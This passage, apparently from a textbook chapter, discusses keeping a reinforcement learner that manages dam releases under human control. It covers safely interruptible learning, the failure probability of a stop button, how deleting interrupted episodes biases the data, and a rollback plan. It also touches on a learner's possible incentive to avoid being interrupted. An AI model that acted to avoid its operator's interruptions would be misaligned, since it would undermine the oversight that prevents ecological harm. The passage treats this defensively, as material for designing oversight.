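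These results describe behavior in the long run, and a learner that acts once a year at a dam may never get there. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so they don't cover irreversible actions.

The proofs also require a stop button that sometimes fails, because a learner that people always interrupt in some situation can't find out what would have happened there. In one version of the proof, the button works with probability 1 − c/√n on the learner's nth visit to a situation. With c = 1, it has a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. For a real river, I would choose a button that always works and give up the proof's guarantee.

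Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. The factory's learner used such a method. It had trained in simulation, so interruptions on the real network could not change its policy, but they might if it learned while deployed.

Deleting the interrupted episodes from the data can also bias the learner. If the dam's operator cuts a release short whenever a flood begins, deleting those records leaves only the high releases that went well. It is better to keep the records, mark the interruptions and include flood damage in the reward. This penalizes the learner for floods without giving it an incentive to avoid the operator.

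### A rollback plan

The owner should write a rollback plan before the learner makes its first release.

| Part of the plan | At the dam |
|---|---|
| Saved versions | Every policy, with its data and code, stored where the learner cannot delete it |
| Rehearsed fallback | Normal releases, with a gradual change in flow and a practice handover every year |
| Triggers | A low autumn count, two low adult counts in a row, a faulty gauge or a release outside the limits |
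| Person with authority | A named operator and a deputy, either of whom can stop the learner without asking permission |
| Funds | Money for restocking, habitat repair and compensation |

A practice handover should include restoring a saved version on a separate machine, checking that it reproduces past decisions, and testing the fallback against present conditions. A normal release that was safe ten years ago may not be safe if the river has since warmed or a predator has arrived. Going back to it also may not help once the river has crossed a threshold.

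The person with authority to stop the learner should be able to do so without first proving harm. OpenAI's expert testers had no such power when they doubted the GPT-4o update. Restarting should be harder than stopping. The operator can switch to normal releases without anyone else's approval, but the decision maker should approve a restart only after engineers have explained the fault and dealt with the data it produced.

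The stopping rule affects how much money the owner should set aside. In the earlier value-of-information example, about 5,000 extra adults a year were worth 12 million dollars. If losing 5,000 adults costs the same, stopping after two low adult counts would allow an average of about 83 million dollars (6.9 × 12 million) in damage. Stopping after one low autumn count would allow about 15 million. Even if the chance that the releases are this harmful is only 5 percent, the autumn count saves an expected 3.4 million dollars. The owner can compare that saving with the cost of counting young fish. These figures ignore discounting and the further losses from having fewer parents in the next generation.

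Someone other than the owner should hold the money, in case the company is sold or fails. Like the funding for monitoring, it has to last at least four years after the learner's final release.
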